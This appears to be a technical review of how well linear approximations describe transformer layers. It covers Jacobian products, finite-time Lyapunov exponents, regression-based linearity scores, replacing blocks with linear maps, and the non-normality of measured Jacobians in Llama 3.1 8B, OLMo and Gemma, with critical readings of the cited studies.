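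To compare stacks of different depths, one converts singular values into rates. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, define the finite-time Lyapunov exponents of a stack of T layers as

χ_i(T) = (1/T) ln s_i(T)

where s_i(T) is the i-th singular value of the T-layer Jacobian. An exponent of 0 means that the perturbation ends with its original length, and 0.69 means that it doubles per layer on average. The pair A, Aᵀ has a largest exponent of 1.40, or about a factor of four per layer, while the eigenvalue 0.5 on its own would suggest −0.69.

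In classical dynamics, the Lyapunov exponent is the limit of such a rate as T goes to infinity. As Ostrow and colleagues point out, a transformer has finitely many layers, so it has no such limit. Even if 32 blocks all had the same Jacobian A, the largest exponent over the stack would be −0.52. It would approach its limit of −0.69 only slowly as blocks were added, because A is strongly non-normal and its first application can lengthen a vector fourfold. A finite-time exponent therefore summarizes one stack on one input and can't be used to predict what additional layers would do. It also averages over depth, so an exponent near zero can result from strong growth in early blocks followed by strong shrinkage in later ones.

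Fernando and Guitchounts provide evidence that this problem extends beyond contrived matrices. They made the layer Jacobians of Llama 3.1 8B normal without changing any eigenvalues, then recomputed their product. The product's effective rank, which counts the directions that carry most of the squared singular values, rose from 7.1 to 45.4. So even knowing every eigenvalue of every layer is not enough to determine how many directions survive.

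Multiplication does impose one constraint: each additional matrix can only keep or reduce the rank of the product, as *Transforming Rank* (2026) notes in a study of feedforward blocks. If one block's Jacobian removes a direction, no later Jacobian in the linear system can restore it. The skip connection counteracts this loss by adding the identity at each layer. *Transforming Rank* finds that the placement of normalization controls the balance between the skip connection and the sublayer, and so how much rank the product loses.

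Some theoretical models do have fixed points over depth. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, reviews idealized versions of attention in which every layer has the same weights and the tokens gather into clusters as depth increases. Farid tested for this clustering in GPT-2 by averaging the unit-length vectors of all tokens and measuring the length of the average, which is 1 if all the vectors point the same way. With random weights, this length rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the twelve blocks, as the idealized model predicts. In the trained model, it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87, so the tokens didn't gather further with depth.

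A few activations in trained models are enormous and nearly the same for every input, and Farid suggests that one could treat these as something close to a fixed point. He also emphasizes that a stack of 6 to about 100 layers requires finite-time versions of attractors and Lyapunov exponents. He surveyed about 200 papers and found no study of saddles over the depth of a transformer. That leaves out a substantial part of recurrent analysis, since saddles separated the memories in the three-bit network.

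### How far the approximation reaches

For the deviation equation there is always some neighbourhood in which the linear term dominates, provided that the Jacobian doesn't send the deviation to zero. A real run satisfies the equation with no leftover constant, so by Sussillo and Barak's criterion the usable deviations start at zero, just as they do at a fixed point. The quadratic term sets the upper limit. Define the remainder of block ℓ as

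r_ℓ(δ) = F_ℓ(h̄_ℓ + δ) − F_ℓ(h̄_ℓ) − J_ℓ δ

If the Jacobian changes by at most M_ℓ per unit of distance, then the error satisfies |r_ℓ(δ)| ≤ ½ M_ℓ |δ|². Halving the deviation δ reduces this bound to a quarter and halves the bound on the error relative to the deviation.

Errors from early blocks pass through all the later ones. The exact deviation after L blocks is

δ_L = J_{L−1} ⋯ J_0 δ_0 + Σ_i J_{L−1} ⋯ J_{i+1} (r_i(δ_i) − ε_i)

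The sum runs over all blocks, and ε_i is zero when the reference is a real run. Skifstad and colleagues prove a bound of this form for a model with feedback steering, where each Jacobian also includes the controller's effect. If later Jacobians amplify a direction, they also amplify any error in that direction, so a deviation that starts small can leave the valid range halfway through the stack. The bound requires M_ℓ, which is hard to determine for a real block. Skifstad and colleagues estimate it from sampled runs.

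The range over which the linear approximation is valid also depends strongly on direction. A normalized sublayer is affine along the direction of the activation, so its linear approximation, with the constant included, is exact there. In the two-number example, the approximation and the exact formula both give a first output of 3.4 after a move from (1, 7) to (2, 14). After a move of the same length at a right angle, to (8, 6), the approximation gives 19.0 and the exact formula gives 12.8.

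The range also depends on the length of the activation. If h becomes twice as long, the derivative of g(norm(h)) halves and its second derivative falls to a quarter, so the approximation works over twice the distance. A perturbation of length 5 could be tiny in one layer and far too large in another, so it makes sense to report perturbations relative to the length of the residual stream. Aubry and colleagues found that activations grow with depth in most of the trained models they studied. Other things being equal, a longer activation brings a sublayer's Jacobian closer to the identity.

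Softmax makes the linear approximation fail in a different way. Suppose attention is split between two tokens whose scores differ by 4. The favoured token gets a weight of 0.982, which changes at that point by only 0.018 per unit of score. If its score drops by 4, the linear approximation puts its weight at 0.911, but the true weight is 0.5. We can tell from the small derivative that one token has nearly all the weight, but not how large a change in score would shift most of the weight to the other.

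Mathematicians have extended the Hartman–Grobman theorem to systems whose equations change over time. *Exponential trichotomy and global linearization of non-autonomous differential equations* (2023) credits Palmer with doing this in 1973. *Smooth Linearization of Nonautonomous Difference Equations with a Nonuniform Dichotomy* (2017) proves a result for discrete steps whose linear parts are invertible matrices. This setting looks much like a transformer when we track deviations from the reference run, because a deviation of zero always maps to zero.

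These theorems assume an exponential dichotomy, meaning that over unlimited time some directions shrink exponentially and the rest grow exponentially. For a finite stack with invertible Jacobians, one can always find new coordinates that make the deviations exactly linear, by labelling each state at layer ℓ by the initial deviation that leads to it and applying the Jacobians to that deviation. But computing these coordinates requires the original nonlinear network, so we learn nothing about how the model works from the fact that they exist. The theorems are informative because they control the coordinates over infinitely many steps, and a transformer has only finitely many layers. No result of this kind lets us use a Jacobian taken at one prompt to describe a whole region of prompts.

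The aim of Koopman analysis is a description that is linear over a whole region. It replaces the state with functions of the state, on which even a nonlinear system acts linearly. This generally takes infinitely many functions, so practical versions fit a finite set to recorded data. Their accuracy must be checked empirically, as with a regression, because it doesn't follow from a derivative at one point.

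### What happens at other token positions

The deviation at one position depends on the deviations at all earlier positions:

δ_{t,ℓ+1} ≈ Σ_{s≤t} J_{ts,ℓ} δ_{s,ℓ}

Here J_{ts,ℓ} is the submatrix that links position s at the input of block ℓ to position t at its output. Aubry and colleagues compute these submatrices separately for different pairs of positions, leaving out the skip connection. Most studies keep only the submatrix that links the last token's input to its own output.

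Adding a vector at the last position only can't change the earlier positions, because information in a transformer flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The product of the last token's own submatrices therefore gives the complete first-order effect on that token at every later layer. These submatrices still depend on the context, since attention at the last position uses the earlier tokens.

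The last-token system can't represent the effect of changing an earlier word, because the change has to reach the last position through attention, possibly by way of other tokens. Much of what a language model does with a prompt takes place along these routes. With ten tokens and 32 blocks, there are about 273 million sequences of positions that go from the first token to the last without moving backward, and the full Jacobian adds up the contributions of all of them.

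Skifstad and colleagues intervene at the last position each time the model generates a token. Their planned linear system covers only a single pass through the layers, but each altered token becomes part of the context for the next one. They apply the same controller at every token and suggest treating the influence of earlier choices as a disturbance.

Fernando and Guitchounts take the last token's activation from a real text and pass it through an isolated copy of each block, with no other tokens. Softmax over a single token always gives a weight of 1, so the attention weight is constant and its derivative is zero. If the token's attention weight on itself is 0.1 in the real text, the isolated calculation also makes the direct path through attention ten times too strong. An isolated block generally doesn't map one recorded activation to the next either, so the expansion points don't form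 a run of the single-token model. The matrices are exact derivatives of each block acting on a single token, but their product isn't the cumulative Jacobian for the original text.

Ostrow and colleagues keep the connections between tokens. They treat depth as time and the token sequence as space, and take the derivative of the final layer at position t + τ with respect to an earlier layer at position t. The singular values of this derivative measure how much a perturbation grows by the time it reaches a position τ tokens later. This measure corresponds to an exponent that physicists use for disturbances that travel as they grow.

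### Coordinates and cuts

Fixed-point analysis already involves a choice of variables. Pagan, Valente and colleagues (2023), in *Brief technical note on linearizing recurrent neural networks*, compare two equivalent ways to write the same network. One follows each unit's total input x, and the other follows its output r = g(x). If W is the weight matrix and D is the diagonal matrix of the slopes of g at the fixed point, the two linear systems are

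x_{k+1} = W D x_k + u_k

r_{k+1} = D W r_k + D u_k

The matrices WD and DW have the same eigenvalues but different eigenvectors, and multiplying a trajectory of the first system by D gives a trajectory of the second. The external input u enters the first system the same way in every state, whereas in the second it passes through D, which depends on the state. Pagan and colleagues note that Maheswaranathan and Sussillo used the second form in their study of words like "not". Only the second form makes a changing response to the input directly visible, although both describe the same behaviour.

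Such a change of variables doesn't preserve singular values. Let W have rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), and let the slopes in D be 1 and 0.1. WD and DW both have eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.05, but the largest singular value is 0.54 for WD and 2.06 for DW. At the first step, every perturbation shrinks when measured in x, while some roughly double when measured in r. A fixed change of variables doesn't alter the average growth rate over an infinitely long run, but over 32 layers, one that makes the final perturbation 100 times as long adds 0.14 to the exponent. Replacing eigenvalues with finite-time exponents therefore makes the results depend on how one measures length.

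In a transformer, even the eigenvalues of a layer Jacobian depend on the choice of coordinates, because the coordinates can differ from layer to layer. The skip connection makes it natural to use the same ones throughout. But if the norm of the residual stream doubles across a block, measuring perturbations relative to that norm changes an eigenvalue of 1 to 0.5. Both measurements are legitimate, but the relative one is closer to what the next sublayer receives, since that sublayer normalizes its input.

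The boundaries between blocks are also a convention. Suppose four successive sublayers have the Jacobians A, Aᵀ, Aᵀ and A from the earlier example. If they are grouped into two blocks, each block's Jacobian has an eigenvalue near 16.5. If the blocks start one sublayer later, the middle pair forms a block with Jacobian (Aᵀ)², whose only eigenvalue is 0.25. The product of all four is the same in both cases, so claims about a complete stretch of layers are safer than claims that a particular block expands or contracts.

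Leaving out the skip connection, as Aubry and colleagues do, lowers every eigenvalue by exactly one. The singular values also change, but there is no equally simple rule for how, so two studies can report different singular values for the same block without contradicting each other.

### What remains of each benefit

| Fixed-point analysis | Linearization around a transformer's run |
|---|---|
| A few expansion points describe much of the network | Every input supplies its own point at every block, and the mathematics gives no reason for them to reduce to a few |
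| The constant term vanishes, or is negligible at slow points | It vanishes only for deviations from a real run; for whole activations, it contains everything a normalized sublayer adds |
| One matrix acts repeatedly, so eigenvalues give time constants | Different matrices act once each; singular values of their product give the total growth, and finite-time Lyapunov exponents give an average rate for that stack |
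| Eigenvectors show what enters a memory and where the network stores it | Singular vectors of the cumulative Jacobian show which early changes matter most and where they end up, for one input |
| Eigenvalues don't depend on the choice of variables | Singular values and finite-time exponents do, and so do a block's eigenvalues if the coordinates or the boundaries between blocks change |
| The Hartman–Grobman theorem guarantees the qualitative behaviour near a hyperbolic point | The Taylor remainder limits the error near the run, and errors accumulate across blocks |
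| The hidden state carries the effect of all earlier words | The last token's Jacobian covers changes at that token; changes to earlier words require the submatrices between positions |
| One mechanism covers many inputs | Only measurements can show whether Jacobians at different inputs are similar enough for this |

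## Regression tests of whether one layer's output is a linear function of the last

If a transformer block were a single affine function, its Jacobian would be the same at every input, so one matrix per block would replace the thousands computed from different prompts. A regression can test a version of this idea by measuring how much of a layer's output a single linear map can reproduce across many tokens.

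### The score of 0.99

Razzhigaev and colleagues ran this test on a range of open decoder models (models that predict the next token), including members of the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families. Let X be the matrix of residual-stream vectors entering a layer, with one row per token, and Y the matrix of vectors leaving it, both with the mean vector subtracted. Dividing each matrix by the square root of the sum of its squared entries gives X̃ and Ỹ. The linearity score is

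score = 1 − min_A |X̃A − Ỹ|²

where the minimum runs over all square matrices A. The formula adapts an older measure, Procrustes similarity, which allows only rotations and reflections. With A unrestricted, the score is the familiar R² of a regression, pooled over coordinates: the share of Y's total variance that the best linear map explains.

The scores were close to 1 at every layer of every decoder tested, and the paper's headline figure is 0.99. When Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted each layer's input from its output, which removes the skip path, the scores fell considerably. They also found that each block adds a vector that is short compared with the residual stream, which they say partly explains the high scores. In some layers of OPT-1.3B, the errors had a long tail, so the linear map failed badly on a few tokens.

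The average score with the skip path included fell during pretraining. During fine-tuning, the score without the skip path rose in all 28 combinations of seven models and four tasks, by 0.004 to 0.382.

### How the skip connection raises the score

Write F = Y − X for what the block adds. Any matrix A can be written as I + B, so predicting Y from X leaves exactly the same error as predicting F from X. The two scores differ only in what they divide this error by:

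1 − score(Y) = (1 − score(F)) · |F|²/|Y|²

Suppose that F is one tenth the size of X and completely unpredictable from it. Then score(F) is 0 and |Y|² is 1.01 |X|², so score(Y) is 1 − 0.01/1.01, or 0.990. The best linear map from X to Y is the identity, which contains no information about the block. Score(Y) is 0.917 if F is 0.3 times the size of X, and 0.80 if F is half the size of X.

Razzhigaev and colleagues found that blocks add short vectors to their input, so the skip path alone guarantees a score close to 0.99. The same score would be impressive for a block that added a vector half the size of its input, because a linear map would have to explain 95% of the addition. *MLLM-Microscope* (2026) applies the score to models that also process images and includes a version without the skip path.

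Pooling the variance over coordinates creates a second problem, because a few directions can dominate the total. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) found that two of GPT-2's 768 directions account for 90% of the variance in its residual stream after block 3. Salfati then kept only the highest-variance directions in blocks 3 to 8 and measured perplexity (lower is better). With 64 directions, which hold about 99% of the variance, perplexity rose from 47 to 524. With 256 directions, which hold 99.9%, it was still 145. A linear map can therefore score 0.99 while losing much of the information the model uses to predict the next token.

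*Jump to Conclusions* (2023) compared fitted linear maps between layers with the identity map and found that the identity failed between most layers of BERT. BERT normalizes after each residual addition, so every sublayer rescales the whole residual stream. Unlike the identity, a fitted matrix can compensate for much of this rescaling.

### A regularizer with an unexpected effect

Razzhigaev and colleagues also tried to change the linearity of models during training. They pretrained small models with the Mistral architecture, of 150 million and 650 million parameters, on two datasets of simple, clean text. To the training loss they added a penalty for differences between the vectors of successive layers. One version used the squared distance and the other used

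L = λ Σ (1 − cos(h_ℓ, h_{ℓ−1}))

The linearity scores went down with the cosine version, even though pulling successive vectors together should make a model look more linear. Razzhigaev and colleagues hypothesize that the model compensates for the lost variation between layers with more nonlinear processing.

The cosine version also improved performance. The average score on the SuperGLUE language tasks rose from 41.1 to 42.8 for the smaller model and from 43.3 to 46.1 for the larger one. GPT-4's average grade for the larger model's short stories rose from 5.39 to 6.08. These gains are weak evidence that nonlinearity helps. A third of the larger model's SuperGLUE gain came from one set of yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 48.5% to 57.5%, and the results have no error bars. The penalty also changed other things besides linearity, so the improvement could have another cause.

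### Fits to what a layer adds

The MLP is a better target for regression than the full residual stream, because it has no skip path of its own and works on each token separately. Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022) tested BERT's MLPs in *How to Dissect a Muppet*. They wrote BERT's output as a sum of four terms, from the input embedding, the attention sublayers, the MLPs and the biases. If the attention weights and normalization factors are fixed, every term except the MLP term is a linear combination of vectors. But the usual activation functions are nearly linear for large positive inputs, so training could have left the MLPs nearly linear too.

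Mickus and colleagues regressed each MLP's output on its input, using almost 900,000 tokens of European Parliament proceedings. The linear maps left 30 to 60% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer. A full residual stream can still score near 0.99. If a block adds a vector one tenth the size of its input and a linear map misses 60% of the variance in that addition, the formula above gives 0.994.

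Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, repeated the test on three small decoders and measured R² on held-out tokens. In GPT-2, R² was 0.996 at block 2 and 0.22 at block 8 (numbering from zero). Pythia-160m has the same width, depth and activation function as GPT-2, but its R² at block 1 was 0.45, compared with 0.95 for GPT-2. Whipp concludes that each block's linearity is learned rather than determined by the architecture. R² varied with depth in nearly the same way on Wikipedia articles, *Moby-Dick* and a book of mathematical puzzles.

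Some individual R² values are less reliable. For GPT-2's block 10, Whipp reports 0.67, 0.74 and 0.43 from different samples and splits of the data.

The high scores have different causes, and only Pythia's block 0 is close to linear across many output directions. At GPT-2's block 2, a single output direction accounts for almost all of the score, and R² for the median coordinate is only 0.16. At Pythia's block 0, the total R² is lower, at 0.92, but the median coordinate reaches 0.89, and the fit needs 376 directions to reach 90% of its full R².

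Whipp also tested whether products of pairs of linear features could explain what the linear maps miss. Adding up to 16 such products raised R² by less than 0.01 in the median block, so the missing part is not a simple multiplicative correction.

For two MLPs of the larger TinyLlama-1.1B, R² was only 0.04 to 0.07. A shortage of data could partly explain these low values. If the fit used 12,000 tokens, as in Whipp's survey of the smaller models, estimating 2,048 weights per output coordinate would raise the error on new tokens by about a fifth. A linear map that could explain 20% of the variance with unlimited data would then have an R² of about 0.04.

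Overfitting has the opposite effect, raising R², when researchers score a fit on its own training tokens. Salfati fitted a linear map from the input of each whole block of Mistral 7B to what the block adds, and R² rose with depth from 0.17 at the first block to 0.93 at the last. The fit used 8,192 tokens and 4,096 input dimensions, and Salfati appears to have computed R² on those same tokens. An ordinary regression of that size would explain about half the variance of pure noise, though Salfati's penalty on large weights reduces this effect. The fit also didn't subtract the mean, so a constant vector that the block adds to every token can raise R².

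Salfati reads the rise as a shift from nonlinear processing to nearly linear refinement, but it could also reflect how much context each token's vector already contains. The regression predicts what a block adds at one token from that token's own vector, so whatever attention brings in from other tokens counts as error, even if attention is perfectly linear. The first block starts from bare word embeddings, which are the same for every occurrence of a word and can't predict anything that depends on context. By the last block, the vector contains much of that context. For GPT-2, Salfati gives R² of about 0.95 at every depth, far above Whipp's values for many of the MLPs. The corresponding table lists GPT-2 blocks 15, 25 and 31, although the model has only 12 blocks, so the 0.95 can't be a block-by-block measurement.

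In *CAST*, Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear map to each layer of GPT-2, RoBERTa, Llama-3.2-1B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, using activations from before the skip connection is added. In GPT-2, the number of the fitted map's singular values above a threshold fell from 740 at layer 1 to 323 at layer 3, then rose to 756 at the last layer. Fu and colleagues describe this pattern as compression followed by expansion. They also found it in the other two decoders, but not in RoBERTa, whose attention is bidirectional.

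Their evidence that a linear map describes a layer well is hard to accept. They define the residual norm as the size of the error divided by the size of the output. For a best linear fit to centred data, this ratio can't exceed 1, because a map that always predicts zero achieves 1. Yet their values for GPT-2 run from 8.9 to 38.4. They may not have divided the errors by the size of the output, in which case the growth of these values with depth could reflect growing activations as much as growing nonlinearity. A comparison fit with random nonlinear features had lower errors, but it predicted nonlinear features of the output rather than the output itself, so the two errors aren't comparable. Whipp does not interpret the singular values of a fitted map, on the grounds that the scale of a few extreme coordinates dominates them.

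### Replacing layers with linear maps

A more direct test is to put the fitted map into the model and measure how well the model still works. The harm to the model often doesn't match the share of variance the map leaves unexplained. In llama-160m, Whipp replaced the MLP of block 0 with a linear map that had an R² of 0.96, and perplexity rose by 76 from a baseline of about 41. In TinyLlama, the maps with R² below 0.1 raised perplexity by only 3 to 5 from a baseline of about 20.

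In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) replaced MLPs with linear maps, one at a time, in six models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. In GPT-2 Large, no replacement raised perplexity by more than 3.7%. In Pythia-2.8B, the smallest increase was 1.9%, while replacing the first layer's MLP raised perplexity by 513%. Balogh also trained a small classifier to choose between the MLP and the linear map at each token. In GPT-2 models, it could send 25 to 56% of tokens through the linear map while raising perplexity by less than 1%.

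Whether a token needed the MLP's nonlinearity depended on its context rather than on the word itself. Balogh listed the tokens that most needed the MLP in one set of Wikipedia articles, but the list didn't predict which tokens would need it in other articles. The correlation between a token's need for the MLP in the two sets was 0.04.

Balogh also reports that replacing four of GPT-2 Medium's MLPs with linear maps and then training the model further improved its perplexity by 10.2%. But the same training without the replacement improved it by 14.8%, so this result doesn't show that the nonlinearity was harmful. A version that switched between the linear map and the MLP improved it by 17.3%.

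Replacing a whole block with a linear map must be compared with deleting the block. Deletion leaves the skip path in place, so it amounts to replacing the block with the identity. Razzhigaev and colleagues removed the most linear layers one after another, and in a second version replaced them with linear maps trained to imitate the original layers. Perplexity rose less with the trained maps than with deletion. *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* (Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher, 2025) reports results for Mistral-7B without further training. The original model averages 70.2% on eight benchmarks.

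| Part of Mistral-7B | Average after deletion | Average with linear maps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 65.5 | 66.1 |
| 8 blocks | 56.2 | 59.4 |
| 12 blocks | 37.3 | 49.4 |
| 8 attention sublayers | 69.4 | 70.0 |
| 12 attention sublayers | 66.5 | 68.3 |
| 16 attention sublayers | 52.9 | 58.8 |

When only a few layers are replaced, the skip path accounts for most of the retained accuracy. The deletion method chooses its layers by a different criterion, so the gap between the columns isn't due only to the linear maps. The attention results are still striking, because replacing a quarter of the attention sublayers with maps that act on each token separately barely lowers the average accuracy, even though such maps move no information between tokens.

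A model can keep most of its benchmark accuracy despite serious damage. In *ReplaceMe*, Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025) removed a contiguous quarter of the blocks of Llama 3 8B Instruct. With nothing in their place, the model kept 82.5% of its benchmark accuracy, but its perplexity on a word-prediction test rose from 3.1 to 2,217. Replacing the blocks with a linear map fitted by least squares lowered perplexity to 20.2 and raised accuracy to about 90% of the original. A map fitted to match directions rather than distances lowered perplexity to 15.9. Both maps did much better than the identity, which is equivalent to removing the blocks without a replacement, but remained far from the original model. Least-squares maps fitted to ordinary web pages retained 80% of the accuracy, compared with 90% for those fitted to instructions and answers.

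This dependence on the data becomes serious when several blocks are replaced in sequence. Salfati replaced the last block of Mistral 7B, which raised perplexity by 1.71. Replacing five blocks in sequence raised it by 151, and R² fell from 0.94 to 0.60 over the sequence. Each replacement slightly changes the next block's inputs from those it received in the original model.

### Hewitt's objection

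Some researchers justify linear methods by noting that the residual stream is a sum of layer outputs. John Hewitt, in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, asks what the stream is supposed to be linear with respect to. It is linear in the layers' contributions, since it adds them all with weight 1. But if we add a vector v to the stream at some layer, the later layers receive a different input and make different contributions, so the final state is not simply the old one plus v, or plus some simple function of v.

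Hewitt adds that a network without skip connections is linear in the same sense, because its state is also a weighted sum of layer outputs, with weight 1 on the latest layer and 0 on all earlier ones. So if this property justified linear methods for transformers, it would justify them for every neural network.

 

The best reply concerns derivatives rather than sums. If D is the Jacobian of what a block adds, a small change v in the block's input becomes v + Dv with a skip connection and Dv without one. When D is small, v is therefore mostly preserved in a network with skip connections and mostly lost in one without them.

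However, the difference guarantees little over many layers. If no D stretches any vector by more than a factor of 0.1, one block changes v by at most 10% of its length, but the limit for 32 blocks is about 20 times its length. A short addition doesn't guarantee a small D either. Whether v survives in a trained model therefore has to be tested empirically, and Hewitt largely agrees. He grants that adding vectors to the stream often changes high-level behaviour as intended, perhaps because skip connections make functions of this kind easier to learn. He advises judging such methods by their results and not citing the architecture as support.

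### From a fitted map to a Jacobian

A good linear fit over many inputs doesn't imply that the function's derivative matches the fitted slope. For example, if g(x) = x + 0.1 sin(50x) and x is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the best straight line has slope 1 and explains 99.5% of the variance. The derivative is 1 + 5 cos(50x), which ranges from −4 to 6. The sine term barely affects the fit because its amplitude is only 0.1, but it changes the derivative by up to 5.

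If a function's curvature is limited, a close linear fit must also have nearly the right slope. Suppose the error of a linear fit to a function on the whole real line never exceeds ε, and the function's second derivative never exceeds M in size. Then the slopes of the fit and the function differ by at most √(2εM) at any point. But regressions report an average error rather than a maximum, and the long tails in OPT-1.3B show that the maximum can be much larger than the average. M is also hard to determine for a real block.

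A poor fit also doesn't rule out local linearity. For the same inputs, the best straight line through |x| is flat and explains none of the variance, although |x| is exactly linear on either side of zero. An MLP with an R² of 0.22 could likewise be almost linear over a useful distance around each token's vector.

By Stein's lemma, the regression matrix equals the average of the true Jacobians when the inputs are normally distributed. The slopes in the two examples do average 1 and 0. Real activations needn't be normally distributed, and if they aren't, the two can differ. For the three Swish points used earlier, the regression slope was 0.71 and the average derivative was 0.55. Even where the lemma holds, the average doesn't measure how much the individual Jacobians differ.

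Regression also can't separate inputs that always vary together. If two coordinates of the residual stream are equal for every recorded token, a layer that copies the first produces the same data as one that copies the second. Their Jacobians differ, because a Jacobian gives the effect of changing one coordinate while the other stays fixed. This matters for interventions, which often push activations in directions that ordinary text rarely produces.

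An MLP with the same Jacobian at every input would be affine, so a linear map with a constant would fit it perfectly. If the regression had enough data, the low scores in BERT and in the middle of GPT-2 therefore mean that the Jacobians of those MLPs change from input to input. This inference fails for a whole block, because the unexplained variance may come from other tokens.

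## Measured Jacobians of trained transformers

Researchers can compute a block's Jacobian directly instead of inferring it from how well a regression fits. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) did this for every block of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, at the last token of 1,000 passages from WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. They analysed OLMo at three stages of pretraining, namely step 0, when its weights are random, step 471,000, and the final step, about 1.41 million. The architecture is the same at each stage, so any property that only the trained network has must come from training.

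They then averaged each block's 1,000 Jacobians. The eigenvalues and several other results describe this mean matrix rather than the Jacobian at any one input.

### Non-normality and depth

A normal matrix maps the directions it stretches most back into the subspace they span. Fernando and Guitchounts measure how close a block's Jacobian comes to this with a quantity they call self-alignment. It is the overlap between the subspaces spanned by the 64 input directions that the Jacobian stretches most and by the 64 output directions it maps them to. The overlap is 1 if the subspaces coincide and about 0.016 (64/4,096) if they are unrelated.

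In Llama, self-alignment rises from 0.04 at block 2 to 0.70 at block 29, counting from zero. The averages over early, middle and late blocks show the same direction of change in every trained model:

| Model | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.635 | 0.951 | 0.979 |
| OLMo 3 7B, fully trained | 0.428 | 0.653 | 0.859 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.073 | 0.299 | 0.556 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.005 | 0.061 | 0.660 |

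Fernando and Guitchounts call the change monotonic, but in Gemma self-alignment falls to its lowest value at block 9 before it rises. The untrained OLMo is nearly symmetric in all but its first few blocks. Training therefore creates the pattern mainly by making early and middle blocks less symmetric.

The Henrici departure is a second measure of non-normality. The sum of a matrix's squared entries is at least as large as the sum of its squared absolute eigenvalues, and the two are equal only for normal matrices. Dividing the difference between the sums by the first sum and taking the square root gives the Henrici departure. In Llama it falls from 0.91 to 0.47, which means the difference falls from 83% to 22% of the first sum.

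The skip connection probably explains much of the late symmetry. When Fernando and Guitchounts subtracted the identity from Llama's Jacobians, the remainder's self-alignment stayed below about 0.20 at every depth, while its norm fell across the layers from 0.963 of the full Jacobian's norm to 0.518. They argue that the low self-alignment rules out the skip connection as the cause, but the drop in norm suggests the opposite. The late blocks appear to still compute something strongly non-normal, but it is small enough for the identity to hide it. Longer activations would have this effect in Llama, since they shrink the derivative of whatever a normalized sublayer adds.

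Averaging can also make a block look more symmetric, because the identity is present in all 1,000 Jacobians and is unchanged by averaging, while the parts that differ from prompt to prompt partly cancel. The eigenvalues of a mean can differ greatly from those of the matrices in it. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 4) and (0, 0.5) and its transpose are both strongly non-normal, and both have 0.5 as their only eigenvalue. Their mean is symmetric and has eigenvalues 2.5 and −1.5.

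Fernando and Guitchounts computed the condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, separately for each sample, so it doesn't have this problem. In Llama, its median is about 10⁶ in the early blocks, between 10² and 10³ in the middle blocks, and 10⁵ or 10⁶ in the late blocks. The middle blocks therefore distort their input least, although their Jacobians are still far from normal.

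### Complex eigenvalues and rotation

At every block of every model, about 98% of the mean Jacobian's eigenvalues come in complex pairs. Because these pairs describe rotations, Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that transformers route information through rotations at every depth.

A random matrix has nearly the same share of complex eigenvalues. A real d × d matrix with independent, normally distributed entries has on average about √(2d/π) real eigenvalues. That is 51 for d = 4,096, which leaves 98.8% complex, and 40 for Gemma's width of 2,560, which leaves 98.4%. Adding the identity for the skip connection doesn't change any imaginary part, so the count stays the same. The 98% is expected of a large matrix with no special structure, so it isn't evidence that training produced rotations.

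The count also doesn't reflect how far each pair rotates its plane. An eigenvalue counts as complex if its imaginary part is above 10⁻⁶, so 1 + 0.01i counts even though it rotates its plane by only 0.6° per application. The rotation angles would be more informative than the number of pairs.

Low self-alignment isn't evidence of rotation either, although Fernando and Guitchounts describe Llama's early blocks as "near-pure rotators". The matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.25) has only real eigenvalues, yet its self-alignment for one direction is 0.006. A matrix that turns two separate planes by 90° and doubles lengths in one of them has only complex eigenvalues, but its two most stretched directions stay in their own plane, so its self-alignment for two directions is 1. The early blocks are strongly non-normal, but their low self-alignment doesn't show how much they rotate.

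### How many directions survive the whole stack

To follow a perturbation through several blocks, Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians and computed the effective rank of the product:

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), where p_i = s_i² / Σ_j s_j²

Here s_i are the singular values. If n of them are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is n. The effective rank was about 436 for Llama's last block alone, 6.7 for all 32 Llama blocks together, and 5.9 for Gemma's 42 blocks. For the whole OLMo stack, it fell from about 326 before training to about 42 after.

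The larger effective ranks are underestimates, because Fernando and Guitchounts saved computation by keeping only the 512 largest singular values in the Llama calculations and in OLMo's products, which caps those results at 512. For the last block of untrained OLMo, they used all the singular values and got about 4,006. Llama's 436 and the untrained stack's 326 are close enough to the cap that the true values could be several times higher. The small values are more reliable, because in those cases a few singular values hold nearly all of the total. Fernando and Guitchounts say that training lowers OLMo's effective rank by two orders of magnitude, but the drop from 326 to 42 is a factor of eight, and their claim fits only a comparison with the single untrained block.

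They conclude that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions survive to the end, but effective rank can't establish this because it compares singular values only with one another. A matrix that stretches seven directions a thousandfold and leaves the other 4,089 unchanged has an effective rank of 7.1, though it loses none of them. The measurement does show that a few directions are stretched more than all the others. Golden found a similarly low rank in detached Jacobians, so the result doesn't depend on one kind of linearization.

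They also treat the low rank as an upper limit on how many independent features a forward pass can carry from the embedding to the output. But a derivative describes only the effect of small changes. A staircase has zero slope on every step, yet each step is at a different height. Similarly, a model could distinguish many prompts while barely responding to small changes in any of them.

### Removing the non-normal part

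Low effective rank could come from the eigenvalues of the blocks or from their non-normality. To separate the two, Fernando and Guitchounts wrote each mean Jacobian in Schur form:

J = Q (Λ + N) Q*

Q changes to another set of perpendicular axes, and Q* changes back. Λ is diagonal and holds the eigenvalues. N has entries only above the diagonal, and it is zero exactly when J is normal. Scaling N up or down therefore alters the non-normality and leaves every eigenvalue as it was. After rescaling N in all blocks, they multiplied the matrices again and obtained these effective ranks:

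| Model | N removed | N unchanged | N doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

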